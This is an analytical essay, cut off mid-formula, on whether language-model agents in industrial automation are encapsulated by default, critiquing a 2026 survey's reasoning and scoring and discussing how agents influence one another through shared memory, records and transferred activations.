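# Are Prompt-Based AI Agents Encapsulated by Default?

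## What encapsulation means for software and for agents

Encapsulation is a principle of software design in which a programmer puts data, and the operations that work on it, behind a boundary that the rest of the program may cross only through a stated interface. The idea took shape in the early 1970s, object-oriented programming made it routine, and around 2000 researchers included it in the definition of a software agent. It has now come up again with agents built on foundation models, which are large models (here mostly language models) trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Such an agent consists of a foundation model and a scaffold, the ordinary program that feeds the model text, stores its memory and carries out its actions.

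Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* that such agents are encapsulated by default, because the rest of a system interacts with them only through prompts. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what encapsulation is supposed to guarantee, and programmers have used the word for at least three different guarantees.

### Hiding a design decision

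Programmers were already splitting their work into modules by 1972. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how they should choose where one module ends and the next begins. Programmers usually drew a flowchart and made each major step a module. Parnas compared this approach with an alternative, using a small program that produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index. The program takes a list of lines, forms every circular shift of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. From "pump seal leaks" it also makes "seal leaks pump" and "leaks pump seal", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

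In the flowchart version, an input module reads the lines into memory and packs four characters into each machine word. Other modules shift, alphabetise and print the lines, working directly on the tables and packed characters left by earlier steps. If someone later switches to one character per machine word, because the job is small and unpacking wastes time, every module has to change. In the alternative version, a line-storage module contains all the code that depends on the format, so only that module has to change. The rest of the program gets characters by calling functions such as `CHAR(r,w,c)`, which returns character number c of word w in line r.

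This led Parnas to a rule known as information hiding. The designer first lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then makes each module hide one of them from the other modules.

Parnas named three benefits that people expected of modules, and the index example shows where each would come from. Separate groups can develop their modules independently because they have to agree only on function names and parameters, whereas in the flowchart version they must first agree on the table formats. The product is easier to change, for the reason just given. And people can understand the system one module at a time, whereas understanding the flowchart version's output module requires learning something about the alphabetiser, the shifter and the input module as well. Anyone can check the claim about change by counting the modules affected, but the claim about comprehension rests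 on what Parnas called a "subjective judgment" about a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two.

The paper includes a point that matters for agents: the two versions might be identical once assembled, down to the last instruction. They differ in how people divide the work and in the text that programmers read and edit, so the boundary between modules may be absent from the running program. Information hiding in this original sense limits what programmers working on other modules rely on. A program can do this without stopping one running component from reading another's memory, and the reverse is also possible.

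### What objects add

An object bundles data fields with the operations, or methods, that act on them. In *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy*, Liskov (1987) wrote that objects are useful when the rest of the program cannot manipulate an object's representation (the form its data take in memory) and has to call its methods instead. Some programming languages enforce this restriction, while others rely on programmers to follow it. Liskov expected that discipline to decay quickly as programmers modified the program.

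Restricting access does more than conceal the data, because it also lets the author of an object guarantee that the data stay valid. Meyer, Arkadova and Kogtenkov (2021), in *The concept of class invariant in object-oriented programming*, give the example of an object that represents a company, whose assets must equal its equity plus its liabilities. Such a condition is an invariant. A method that raises the equity must adjust at least one of the other two figures before it finishes. The condition may fail for a moment while the method runs, but it has to hold whenever another object can start a new call. In the notation of program proofs, the author shows for every public method that

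`{Pre ∧ INV} body {Post ∧ INV}`

which means that if the method's precondition and the invariant hold when its body starts, then its postcondition and the invariant hold when the body ends. The rest is ordinary induction. If the object starts out valid, and every method that outsiders can call leaves it valid, then it is valid after any number of calls. Callers need to establish only the precondition. They never have to check whether the company's books balance, because no call can leave them unbalanced.

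*Protection in Programming Languages* (Morris, 1973) describes a module that stores a set as a sorted list so that it can find items by binary search, which halves the remaining part of the list at each step. Without the guarantee of encapsulation, outside code could disturb the order, so every method would have to verify it before searching. Verifying the order means looking at every element, and by then the method could have found the item anyway, so binary search would no longer save any time.

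### Three tests

Calling a component "encapsulated" can therefore mean any of three things, each of which can be tested. Hiding means that other components cannot read what is behind the component's boundary. Protection means that they cannot change what is there except in the ways the interface allows. Replaceability means that an engineer can replace what is there without changing the other components.

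Morris had already distinguished the first two, calling them "discovery" and "alteration". Alteration can make a module's own procedures malfunction. Discovery poses no direct threat to those procedures, but it does threaten replaceability, since a programmer who has found out how a module stores its data may write code that depends on those details. Liskov made freedom of substitution the main purpose of encapsulation. If no other module can depend on the details of an implementation, someone can swap in another that meets the same specification. A well-made object has all three properties, which is probably why one word has served for all of them.

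Hiding and protection can exist separately, though. One device that Morris proposed is a "trademark", a mark that only one module can attach to a value. Anyone can read the marked value, but the mark proves which module attached it, much as a testing laboratory's label shows who approved an appliance. If nobody can alter the value in place, as with a pair of numbers, this amounts to protection without hiding. He also described the reverse, in which anyone can seal a value but only the holder of a key can open it. The contents are secret, but the key holder can assume nothing about them because anyone could have sealed them.

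Protection can also fail through a reference leak, in which an object becomes invalid although nobody has touched its hidden data. Meyer and colleagues use the example of objects representing married people, with the invariant that the spouse of my spouse is me. If a method clears one partner's spouse field, that partner's record is in order, but the other's still points to somebody who no longer points back. The second object's fields are still private and unchanged, yet the object is invalid because its validity depended on something outside its boundary.

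A related failure uses only permitted calls. An object calls another object partway through a method, while its invariant is temporarily broken, and the second object calls back before the first has restored the invariant. Meyer and colleagues trace the 2016 theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum network, to this kind of callback. An interface can block outside code from directly accessing an object's data and still allow a sequence of calls that its author never considered.

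Replaceability is the hardest of the three to achieve, and Parnas fell short of it in the program he used to explain information hiding. His circular-shift module hid how it stored or computed the shifts, but its specification also fixed their order, line by line, starting from the original. No other module needed that order, and promising it ruled out a replacement that would have produced the shifts alphabetically from the start and made the alphabetiser unnecessary. Parnas called this a design error. Hiding the storage was not enough, because other programmers can come to depend on anything the interface reveals, including details it didn't need to reveal.

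### Agents encapsulate the choice of action

Researchers who worked on software agents in the 1990s borrowed the vocabulary of object-oriented programming and added to it. In *On agent-based software engineering*, Jennings (2000) adopted Michael Wooldridge's definition of an agent as "an encapsulated computer system that is situated in some environment" and that can act there flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Jennings explained autonomy as the agent's control over its internal state and its own behaviour.

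Objects encapsulate their data and the way they carry out an action, but the caller controls whether the action happens. Once a programmer has made a method public, any other object can call it at any time, and the method runs. Jennings described objects as "totally obedient to one another" for this reason. An agent instead receives a request, and its own code determines whether and how to act on it.

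In *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, a survey from the same period, Wooldridge and Ciancarini explained why this is desirable. A team that builds a whole system designs all its objects and can assume that they serve a common goal. When different organisations build the parts, nobody can assume that an action requested by one part is in the interest of another. They summarised the difference as follows: "Objects do it for free; agents do it because they want to." "Want" is figurative here, and the claim is about which part of the system selects actions.

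ADTmag's *Objects and Agents*, a magazine article for programmers, illustrates this with a factory example. General Motors ran its paint booths as agents. Each booth about to run out of work looked at a posted list of unpainted vehicles and bid for one, bidding more if it was already spraying the right colour. No central plan assigned the vehicles, so when a booth broke down the others took over its work, whereas a fixed schedule would have needed immediate recomputing.

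This definition requires agents to meet two of the three tests, hiding and protection. Wooldridge and Ciancarini specify that other agents cannot access an agent's state, and Jennings specifies that the agent controls it. Neither definition requires replaceability. Jennings does ask for well-defined boundaries and interfaces, which are necessary for exchanging one agent for another, but encapsulating the choice of action arguably makes an exchange harder. Two agents may accept the same messages, yet one may agree to a request that the other declines, and replacing the first with the second will affect a system that relies on the agreement. The industrial guideline that Henkel and colleagues start from also calls an agent an encapsulated entity, so their argument contains the same ambiguity.

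In the same years, ADTmag pointed out that a programmer might be able to inspect every part of an agent's state and still not understand it, especially if the agent contained a neural network: "You can look at it, but you can't always understand what you see." Such an agent is opaque, meaning that nobody, including its builder, can readily understand what is inside. Opacity is easy to confuse with hiding because both can keep an observer from knowing how an agent works. But state is hidden only from particular observers, and an engineer can reveal it by granting them access, whereas an opaque agent remains hard to understand even with full access.

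### A factory with three agents

A factory might run its maintenance with three agents built on language models. A diagnosis agent reads sensor data and fault logs and reports the likely cause of a problem. A planning agent fits the repair into the production timetable, and a purchasing agent orders the parts. A program called the orchestrator starts the agents and passes messages between them. When pump 7 begins to vibrate, the orchestrator forwards the alarm to the diagnosis agent, which reports a worn bearing. The planning agent proposes Thursday night for the repair. The purchasing agent finds no bearing in stock and orders one.

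The factory is invented, but researchers have built or described all of its parts. One system tested in *G2CP* (2026) has a dispatcher that routes queries to a diagnostic agent and to another that looks up repair procedures, required parts and safety rules. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs an agent for fault diagnosis with one for maintenance planning, and *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that schedule maintenance and coordinate spare-parts stock.

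*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match for how the pieces communicate. It simulates a small production line modelled on a real demonstration lab, with one agent per machine and the conveyor's agent orchestrating six specialists. When a stretch of conveyor silently stopped working, the orchestrator sent the workpieces round it in all ten runs.

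That design also contains a textbook case of information hiding in Parnas's sense, but the boundary is around the machines rather than the agents. Each machine has its own tool server, the only component that holds the machine's network address and the exact form of its commands. All the model receives about the machine is each tool's name, description and input format. As Köhle and colleagues point out, an engineer who replaces or extends a machine's functions therefore needs to update only its tool server, not the logic that coordinates the agents. This doesn't show that an engineer could replace the agent on the other side of the tool server as easily.

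### One call to the model

Applying the three tests to an agent requires knowing what its state consists of. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent at time t as a pair, (θₜ, Σₜ). θₜ is the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and Σₜ is the scaffold, which the paper divides into instructions, memory, tools and control logic. A separate symbol, Xₜ, represents the temporary state of a task in progress. All three are involved when the diagnosis agent receives the alarm about pump 7.

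The scaffold first assembles a prompt, which is all the input the model gets in one call. The prompt contains the agent's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the message history, any retrieved documents, and the alarm. The condition of the machinery also arrives as text; *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a software component that processes textual data to control an automation module. The scaffold that Köhle and colleagues built starts every prompt with a fresh summary of the factory's state and removes any operation that is physically impossible at that moment from the list of tools. In a variant without an orchestrator, where the agents write to each other directly, a message from another agent enters the prompt as a user message that begins with the sender's name.

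The model then splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes activations, the numbers produced inside the network as it processes text. It stores some of these numbers, called keys and values, in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token it produces.

Many models next write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before its answer. In the trace for pump 7, the model might compare a worn bearing with a misaligned shaft and settle on the bearing. The trace influences what follows because the model generates each token from all the tokens before it. Whether the caller can read the trace depends on the product and its settings.

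The model's reply comes last. If it requests a tool, say to fetch last month's vibration readings, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Planarian* (2026) describes agents in general as running in this loop of model call, tool call and result. In the simulated factory of Köhle and colleagues, a specialist repeats the loop until the model returns plain text, which the scaffold sends to the orchestrator. A single alarm can therefore trigger a dozen model calls inside the diagnosis agent, while the orchestrator receives one message.

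None of this changes the weights. The model starts each call in the same state, and Ren and colleagues call it a "stateless inference engine." The activations disappear when the call ends. An operator may keep the cache for a while to save computing time, but the weights and tokens determine its contents, so the model can rebuild it from the same text. Some self-improving agents do learn from their own experience by changing their weights, but a training procedure makes those changes, typically on a much longer time scale than a single task.

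Continuity from one call to the next therefore has to come from the scaffold, which stores text and sends it again. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) states formally that the prompt is the only part of the surrounding program's state that reaches the model. Two programs with different internal states are therefore indistinguishable to the model if they keep sending it the same prompts, whatever it replies. Köhle and colleagues apply this by having their scaffold send a current summary of the factory with every call. The scaffold can then cut old messages from the history to save tokens, and the model does not have to reconstruct the position of each workpiece from a long conversation.

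An agent's state is spread across the weights, the activations and cache of a call in progress, the reasoning trace, and whatever the scaffold has stored. These differ so much that there may be no single answer to whether "the agent" is encapsulated. The activations of the call about pump 7 last for seconds and are numbers that few people could interpret. The planning agent's record of Tuesday's repair is a line of text in a file or a database. If someone deletes that line, the agent's next call proceeds as though the repair had never happened, unless a tool finds another record of it.

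## The claim that prompting hides an agent's inner state

Henkel and colleagues wanted to know what engineers had built with foundation models for factories, power grids and warehouses, how mature those systems were, and how they differed from older industrial agents. They discuss encapsulation only briefly, and do so because of one word in the definition they used to decide what counts as an agent.

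### A word from an engineering guideline

Researchers use "agent" for anything from a chatbot to a program that runs a machine, so a survey of agents needs a rule for what to include. For their survey, Henkel and colleagues took the requirement of autonomous action from Wooldridge's textbook and the definition of a foundation model from earlier work. They took the phrase "an encapsulated hardware or software entity" from VDI/VDE 2653, a German guideline on agents in industrial automation, where it describes agents with specified objectives for controlling a technical system. They define an industrial agent as an encapsulated entity that can act autonomously in an industrial system to meet its specified objectives. It uses a foundation model as a central component for interpreting its context, making decisions, and selecting and executing actions.

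The survey came out of a technical committee of the society that publishes the guideline, so the guideline was a natural place to start. Its first part, VDI/VDE's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2018), is a 24-page introduction for people who build or use automation software, and it notes that the industry still had no standard concept of what an agent is. The word "encapsulated" was already in the English definition in the 2010 edition. Slides by Vogel-Heuser (2016) reproduce that definition beside a diagram that shows encapsulation as one of several properties of an agent, along with others such as autonomy, persistence and goal orientation. *An approach for leveraging Digital Twins in agent-based production systems* (Vogel-Heuser, Ocker and Scheuer, 2021) likewise characterises agents by their autonomy, encapsulation and goals.

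None of these definitions explains what encapsulation consists of, and the German version may require less than the English. VDI/VDE treat the German text as authoritative and do not guarantee the translation. Huber and Fischer's student slides, *Künstliche Intelligenz(KI)*, contain a German definition that matches the 2010 English one almost phrase for phrase, but has "abgrenzbare" (able to be marked off from its surroundings) instead of "encapsulated". If the guideline uses the same wording, the definition requires only that people can tell where the agent ends, so an agent with a completely readable memory could meet it. This is only a hint, because the slides do not cite the guideline and the 2010 diagram lists encapsulation as a property anyway.

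*Systematic Comparison of Software Agents and Digital Twins*, an earlier survey by Reinpold, Wagner and colleagues (2023), defines encapsulation more exactly. The survey reviewed 145 publications on industrial agents and on digital twins, which are software representations of physical equipment, and defined a list of capabilities. Under its definition, a system is encapsulated if its "inner states, functions, goals, and strategies are hidden from the outside" and external entities cannot access them. Henkel and colleagues adopted this list to compare the new agents with the old ones. Henkel and Gehlhoff had also worked on the earlier survey.

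### The argument in steps

In September 2025, Henkel and colleagues searched four databases of publications and preprints and found 2,341 distinct records. A language model scored the titles and abstracts against the eligibility criteria. The researchers set the cut-off score using hand-labelled samples, checked some records below it for mistakes, and read the full texts of those above it. They kept 88 publications. Eighty of these date from 2024 or 2025, and only eight report systems at or near operational use.

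The researchers then recorded which capabilities each publication showed. Their rule was to count a capability as supported if the text contained explicit evidence of it, and as not evidenced otherwise. Encapsulation did not fit this rule, because none of the 88 publications explicitly discusses it as a design property. In its place they offered an argument, which runs as follows:

1. Everything outside an agent interacts with it only through prompts.
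2. Other components cannot directly access the model's internal states, reasoning traces or strategy at runtime.
3. Whatever is hidden in this way is encapsulated.

Therefore, agents built on foundation models are encapsulated, although nobody engineered them to be.

Henkel and colleagues state the claims about prompts and access outright. They only imply the link between hiding and encapsulation, which comes from the definition they took from Reinpold and colleagues.

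The argument is most plausible if it covers only what one component can find out about another while the system is running. The wording supports this reading, since the claim about access includes the terms "other system components", "at runtime" and "directly". In the maintenance factory, the planning agent receives a message that pump 7 has a worn bearing. It does not receive the reasoning trace behind that diagnosis, and it cannot fetch the model's activations. The orchestrator forwards only the reply, so both stay hidden even though no engineer wrote code to hide them.

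This version of the argument is about what other components of the running system can access, so several obvious objections don't apply to it. A developer may be able to read the whole exchange in a log afterward, but a developer is not a component of the system. A component may get a useful reply when it asks the diagnosis agent how it reached its answer, but objects also have methods that return data, and they are still encapsulated. Whether anyone could make sense of the activations doesn't matter either, because the claim is only that other components can't access them. If the argument is right, agents even have an advantage over ordinary objects, because a boundary that comes with the way a scaffold calls a model doesn't depend on the discipline that Liskov expected programmers to lose, at least until someone builds a way around it.

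Whether an agent that accepts only prompts also hides its internal state depends on what its scaffold sends back. Henkel and colleagues conclude that prompting "inherently hides internal states", which makes the restriction to prompts the cause of the hiding, but that restriction does not limit what the agent can return. Many databases, for example, accept only text queries, and a suitable query will return every row. The claim that internal state is hidden therefore needs its own evidence, even if every agent accepts only prompts.

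The argument also moves from a claim about access to the model's states, traces and strategy to a conclusion about agents. A prompt interface to the model does not block access to text that the scaffold stores, such as the planning agent's record of Tuesday's repair. If the orchestrator or another agent can open that record, it can read the most useful part of the planning agent's state, even if the model's activations remain inaccessible. The conclusion about whole agents follows only if scaffolds also keep their stored text private.

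### How the survey arrived at 88 out of 88

Encapsulation ranks first among the "most frequently evidenced" capabilities in the survey's results, at 88 of 88 publications. Henkel and colleagues set the capability to supported "by design" instead of coding it from textual evidence. They report this openly, list the exception among the threats to validity, and write that encapsulation "arguably" arises by design. Still, anyone who looks only at the chart of capabilities could easily mistake the figure for a finding.

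They give two reasons for the setting. The first is the argument about prompts, and the second is that their working definition requires encapsulated entities, so anything in the corpus must be one. The second reason would carry some weight if they had checked each publication for encapsulation before including it. But the full-text checks they describe covered only whether the system behaved autonomously beyond generating text and whether a foundation model took part in its decisions. Even if they had checked for encapsulation, the selection would have guaranteed a score of 100%, which would not show how common encapsulation is.

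In the discussion, Henkel and colleagues write that the capability profile supports the definition's emphasis on encapsulation, because over 90% of the systems show it. They derived that number partly from the definition, so it cannot support the definition. In the next paragraph they concede that this part of the definition is "harder to validate empirically", but the corpus has not validated it at all.

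The absence of any discussion in the 88 publications neither confirms nor refutes the claim, because engineers who write up a prototype leave out both what they take for granted and what their system lacks. Reviewers could have tested the claim better by recording, wherever a publication described its architecture in enough detail, which components could read each agent's memory and whether the scaffold passed reasoning traces on.

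Reinpold and colleagues came closer to doing this for older agents. They looked for capabilities in the passages that described the actual implementation, and when a capability was only implicit, the reviewer had to interpret the text. Their table lists roughly 44 of 59 agent implementations, or about three-quarters, as encapsulated. Some of the rest may have been encapsulated without the text showing it. The 2010 guideline had already defined agents as encapsulated, but the reviewers still had to check the implementations. The apparent rise from three-quarters in the old survey to 100% in the new one reflects a change in how researchers coded the property, so it isn't evidence that the agents changed.

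### What the assumption does to the autonomy score

Encapsulation also enters a calculation. Reinpold and colleagues combined their capabilities into scores for four broader properties, and encapsulation counts towards one of them, autonomy. For a publication p, the score is

`score(p) = Σ nᵢ · cap(p,i) / Σ nᵢ`

where nᵢ is the weight of capability i, and cap(p,i) is 1 if the publication shows that capability and 0 if it does not. Both sums run over the capabilities that count towards the property. More complex capabilities have higher weights.

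Nine capabilities count towards autonomy. Interaction with external systems and encapsulation each have a weight of 1. Reactivity, which here includes control of external systems, has a weight of 2. Decision making and mobility (a program's ability to move itself to another computer) have 3 each. Flexibility, proactivity, adaptability and robustness have 4 each. The weights add up to 26, so encapsulation contributes 1/26 of the total, or about 0.04.

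The scores that Reinpold and colleagues published for individual papers match these weights. One paper in their table shows only one of the nine capabilities, encapsulation, and has an autonomy score of 4%. Another shows external interaction, encapsulation, reactivity, decision making and flexibility, which gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 11 out of 26 points, or 42%. This matches its score in the table, which is also the median for all the older agents.

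Henkel and colleagues used the same weighting scheme and reported a median autonomy score of 0.50 for the new agents, against 0.42 for the old ones. They assumed encapsulation in every publication, which raised every score by 1/26. Without that assumption, the median would be about 0.46, and half of the reported lead over the older agents would disappear.

That comparison is unfair to the new agents because the older ones also got a point for encapsulation wherever reviewers found it in the text. Removing that point from the older agents too lowers their median to about 0.38. Assuming instead that all the older agents are encapsulated leaves their median at 0.42, because the papers in the middle of the ranking already had the point.

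| Treatment of the encapsulation point | New agents | Older agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Removed for the new agents only | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Removed for both | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Granted to every agent in both | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The assumption therefore inflates the new agents' score but has no visible effect on the gap between the two groups, provided both are treated the same way. The survey's broader findings on maturity, purposes and limitations do not depend on it.

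The low weight is a major reason this result is harmless. Reinpold and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead emphasize basic capabilities, because a system without encapsulation is not autonomous. If encapsulation were a precondition, a publication without it would score zero for autonomy, however flexible or robust its agents were. An assumption now worth one point in 26 would then decide whether any of the 88 publications described an autonomous agent, so it would need to be tested.

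### Hiding without the other guarantees

If the claims about prompts and access are both true, the step from "hidden" to "encapsulated" holds by definition, because Reinpold and colleagues define encapsulation in terms of hiding. But encapsulation in this sense does not guarantee that an engineer could replace the diagnosis agent without changing the planning agent. Nor does it guarantee that the state is protected from change, unless "cannot be accessed" means that outsiders can neither read the state nor change it. On that wider reading, the argument would need a further premise, because a component that cannot read a model's state might still alter what the model does by sending it messages.

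The difference between hiding an agent's state and protecting it matters because the surveys use encapsulation to assess autonomy. Reinpold and colleagues note that outside control of a system contradicts common definitions of autonomy, which is a good reason to award a point for protection but a poor one to award a point for hiding. If every component in the factory could read the diagnosis agent's memory but none could change it, the agent would still control its own decisions just as much. If no component could read the memory but any of them could overwrite the agent's instructions, the agent would meet the literal requirement of hiding but have very little autonomy. The argument about prompts is evidence of hiding, but it is counted in the autonomy score as evidence that the agent governs itself.

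The argument also doesn't cover the whole definition, which lists inner states, functions, goals and strategies. Henkel and colleagues argue that internal states and strategy are inaccessible, and they add reasoning traces, which conventional agents did not have in this form, but they don't address functions or goals.

A sentence later, Henkel and colleagues return to goals, adding as further support for encapsulation that many architectures assign distinct roles and objectives to individual agents. Distinct roles are evidence of a division of labour, not of hidden goals. Assigning objectives even hurts the case, because an assigned goal is necessarily available to whoever assigned it. If the factory's orchestrator starts the purchasing agent with the instruction to buy parts at the lowest price, then the orchestrator, itself a component of the running system, has the agent's goal in writing.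 An agent may form intermediate goals during a task that no other component can read, but that would have to be shown separately.

Functions are even harder to hide, because an orchestrator needs some description of what each agent does to send an alarm to the right one. Some agents that don't use language models also disclose their functions. In the conventional system that Vogel-Heuser and colleagues designed, the agents for individual machines register their capabilities with a superior agent, which passes the addresses of suitable machines to the agents that represent products. The designers also store each machine's objective function (the formula that its agent tries to optimise) in a standardised description meant to let systems exchange information. The definition, read literally, would exclude these agents, although their designers list encapsulation as one of the defining features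 of an agent.

The sensible way to fix the definition is to read "functions" as how an agent carries out its services, and "goals" as those it has neither received from another component nor published. This reading brings the definition close to Parnas's information hiding and makes it easier for prompt-based agents to meet. Henkel and colleagues do not adopt it, however, and under it, whether an agent is encapsulated depends on which facts about the agent belong to its interface. A prompt interface accepts any text, so it does not determine which facts those are.

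### By-product or design principle

Henkel and colleagues conclude that encapsulation is "a de facto design principle" of these agents, but stress that the designers did not deliberately engineer it. Whether an unintended property can be a design principle is partly a question about words, but the answer affects how far anyone can rely on encapsulation.

There is a fair case for the phrase. "De facto" implies that nobody laid the principle down, and engineers often adopt structure from their tools without choosing it afresh. Reinpold and colleagues attribute the similarity of older multi-agent systems to established tools and de facto standards such as the Java Agent Development Framework, a common software kit for building agents. If using such a kit gave an agent a boundary, the agent would have that boundary even if its programmer never thought about it. Prompting could play the same part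 for agents built on language models. Someone did choose to connect the components by text, and whatever that choice hides from the planning agent is hidden regardless of the motive.

Under Parnas's rule, a designer chooses what to hide. Prompting hides whatever happens to be inside the model, so it can hide a lot without hiding the right things. It may conceal a reasoning trace that the factory's operators would like the planning agent to have. It may also leave exposed the thing most likely to change, such as the phrasing in which the diagnosis agent reports a fault, and the planning agent's instructions may have come to depend on that phrasing.

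Engineers also have no reason to preserve privacy that is only a by-product. Suppose the planning agent chooses better repair times when it can read the diagnosis agent's reasoning. An engineer can change the orchestrator to forward the reasoning trace along with the answer. If the system's designers had adopted information hiding as a principle, somebody would have to justify this exception, because other components might begin to rely on details of the trace. But if the trace was private only because nobody had thought of forwarding it, the change looks like a plain improvement. Henkel and colleagues themselves ask for better monitoring, debugging and auditability in future systems, and work on any of these can give engineers a reason to expose more of an agent's state.

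"Default" is therefore a more accurate word than "principle", because it describes how a system behaves if its builders connect the agents by prompts and add nothing else. The survey could have used its corpus to check how many builders keep this starting configuration.

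## Whether prompts are the only way agents affect each other

Henkel and colleagues' first premise is that everything outside an agent interacts with it only through prompts. Part of this is hard to dispute. If the scaffold gives the model only a prompt, another agent's message, a line from a database and a sensor reading must all become part of a prompt before they can affect the output. An agent that calls its model through a vendor's API can take in information only this way.

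Encapsulation also requires a stated interface, so it must be possible to list the ways one agent can affect another. All these influences reach an agent through its prompt, but knowing this isn't enough to identify where they came from.

The formal model in Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, helps to separate the two ideas. An agent in this model works from its accumulated context and from new responses, which may be a user's query, a tool's result or content retrieved from a database. It can then call tools or send messages to other agents. Three of these events look like this:

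- `(a, t, args)`: agent a calls tool t with some arguments
- `(d, a, ret)`: database d returns some content to agent a
- `(a₁, a₂, msg)`: agent a₁ sends a message to agent a₂

A message is the only event that names two agents. Suppose a₁ calls a tool that writes to database d, and a₂ later retrieves what a₁ wrote. Then a₁ has changed a₂'s prompt, but no single event names both agents. An engineer who treated the messages between agents as the whole interface would miss this connection.

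### A memory that every module can edit

*A Concurrent Modular Agent* (Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for controlling robots with many small programs, called modules, most of which call a language model. Each module has one job, such as describing what the camera sees, and runs on its own schedule. The paper calls the modules "isolated" and specifies that they do not share internal state. But they all read from and write to a common database of text, which they search by meaning, and they can send each other messages.

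One robot built this way, Plantbot, carries a living plant on a mobile base. In an earlier version, each language-model agent had its own memory, and a central chat module gathered their outputs and drove the robot. The team then replaced the separate memories and the central module with the shared database. A soil module now turns sensor readings into sentences such as "The soil is dry" and stores them. An action module retrieves whatever seems relevant, decides whether to act, and stores its instructions. Maruyama and colleagues write that the modules interact "solely via the shared vector store", although the action module also sends its instructions straight to the motor controller.

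Every model in Plantbot still receives a prompt, but the contents of the action module's prompt depend on every module that has written to the database and on a memory manager that prunes and summarises the records. If the memory manager deletes the sentence about dry soil, it can change the robot's next move by keeping that sentence out of another module's prompt. It is not obvious how a list of permitted messages would cover this kind of influence.

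The same team put more than 20 modules into a humanoid robot, ALTER3, and ran it for about 14 hours among visitors at the 2025 Venice architecture biennale. One module chooses memories to delete, and another rewrites the standing instructions of other modules. Three others only exchange messages with each other, and one of these proposed juggling flaming torches to hold people's attention. The module that writes the robot's autobiography works from the 20 latest memories, and the torches later appeared in its text.

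One could object that these modules are parts of a single agent. If the boundary is drawn around the whole robot, the database is inside it, and two modules sharing a memory no more break encapsulation than two methods of an object using the same field. That is a fair objection for ALTER3. But Plantbot's components were agents with their own memories until the team merged those memories, and the models received prompts both before and after the merge. The engineers' design therefore determined where the boundary was, rather than the use of prompts.

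Separate agents can share a store in the same way. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) covers one such system, BIGMAS, which gives its specialised agents a central workspace and has an orchestrator pass them the full shared state. Other systems broadcast messages to all agents, so there is still an identifiable message, even if the sender did not choose who would act on it.

A shared store resembles the common tables in the flowchart version of Parnas's index program, but rewording text is less likely to break other modules than changing how characters are packed. If the soil module starts writing "soil moisture is low", for example, the action module will probably still work. So modules that share text may be easier to replace than modules that share tables, even though they can affect each other just as freely.

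### Stock records and moving parts

Agents can also affect each other through records that nobody set up as shared memory. In the maintenance factory, a damaged bearing makes a pump vibrate at frequencies that depend on the bearing's dimensions and number of rolling elements. A careful diagnosis agent therefore looks up which bearing pump 7 contains. Suppose the purchasing agent cannot get the original type, orders an equivalent, and enters the new part number in the stock record on Tuesday, but the old bearing stays in the pump until Thursday night.

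On Wednesday the vibration gets worse and the diagnosis agent runs again. It retrieves the new part number and searches the readings for the frequencies a damaged bearing of the new type would produce. It doesn't find them, and reports a misaligned shaft.

The purchasing agent has changed a diagnosis without sending anyone a message. The part number entered the diagnosis agent's prompt as an ordinary tool result, and nothing in the orchestrator's message log connects the two agents. The same path could carry a planted instruction, but here a routine update was enough to cause an error. This resembles the reference leak that Meyer and colleagues described for objects. The diagnosis agent's own memory is untouched, but its conclusion depends on something outside its boundary.

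Agents can also affect each other through physical actions. In the simulated production line of Köhle and colleagues, each prompt and its list of tools reflect the factory's current state, so when one agent moves a workpiece, it can change both the description another agent receives and the actions that agent can take. The loop in Plantbot is simpler. The motor module moves the robot, which changes the camera's view, and the vision module then stores a different description for the other modules to retrieve.

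Agents that don't use language models also affect each other through a shared environment. Each time one of General Motors' paint booths made a successful bid, the posted list changed for the others. Jennings's definition requires an agent to be both encapsulated and situated in an environment where it can act, so acting on a shared environment cannot by itself count against encapsulation. An object that reads a file still has private fields, and the diagnosis agent can consult a stock record without exposing its reasoning.

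Agents also affect each other through shared records and machines, so the premise that they interact only through prompts is false. This does not show that one agent can see inside another. Plantbot is a harder case for Henkel and colleagues, because its designers moved the modules' own memory into the common database.

### Passing internal values between models

Every route described so far ends in a prompt. But since 2025, several research groups have built systems that feed one model's internal numbers directly into another model's computation.

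*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) describes the simplest version. In one test, model A is given "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and model B is given only the question of which country Alice is in. The program runs A to layer 26 and takes the activation of its last token. It then runs B to the same layer, replaces B's last-token activation with A's, and lets B continue.

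With two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, B answered 83% of 100 such questions correctly. It answered 2% correctly with no communication and 77% when A wrote it a message, while a single model that had both texts answered 86% correctly. Nothing about the Acropolis entered B's prompt, so the premise that agents affect each other only through prompts is, taken literally, false for this system.

Two later methods transfer the cache of keys and values instead. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect two different models, which they call the Sharer and the Receiver:

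1. Both models process the same question and fill their caches. The Sharer writes no text.
2. The program matches the Receiver's tokens with the Sharer's, and pairs the models' layers, starting from the last and working backwards.
3. For each pair of layers, a small trained network called a fuser combines the two caches. A gate decides for each layer whether to add the result to the Receiver's cache.
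4. The Receiver writes its answer from the altered cache.

At layer n of the Receiver, the new cache is

`Cₙ(X) + Fₙ(Cₙ(X), Sₘ(X))`

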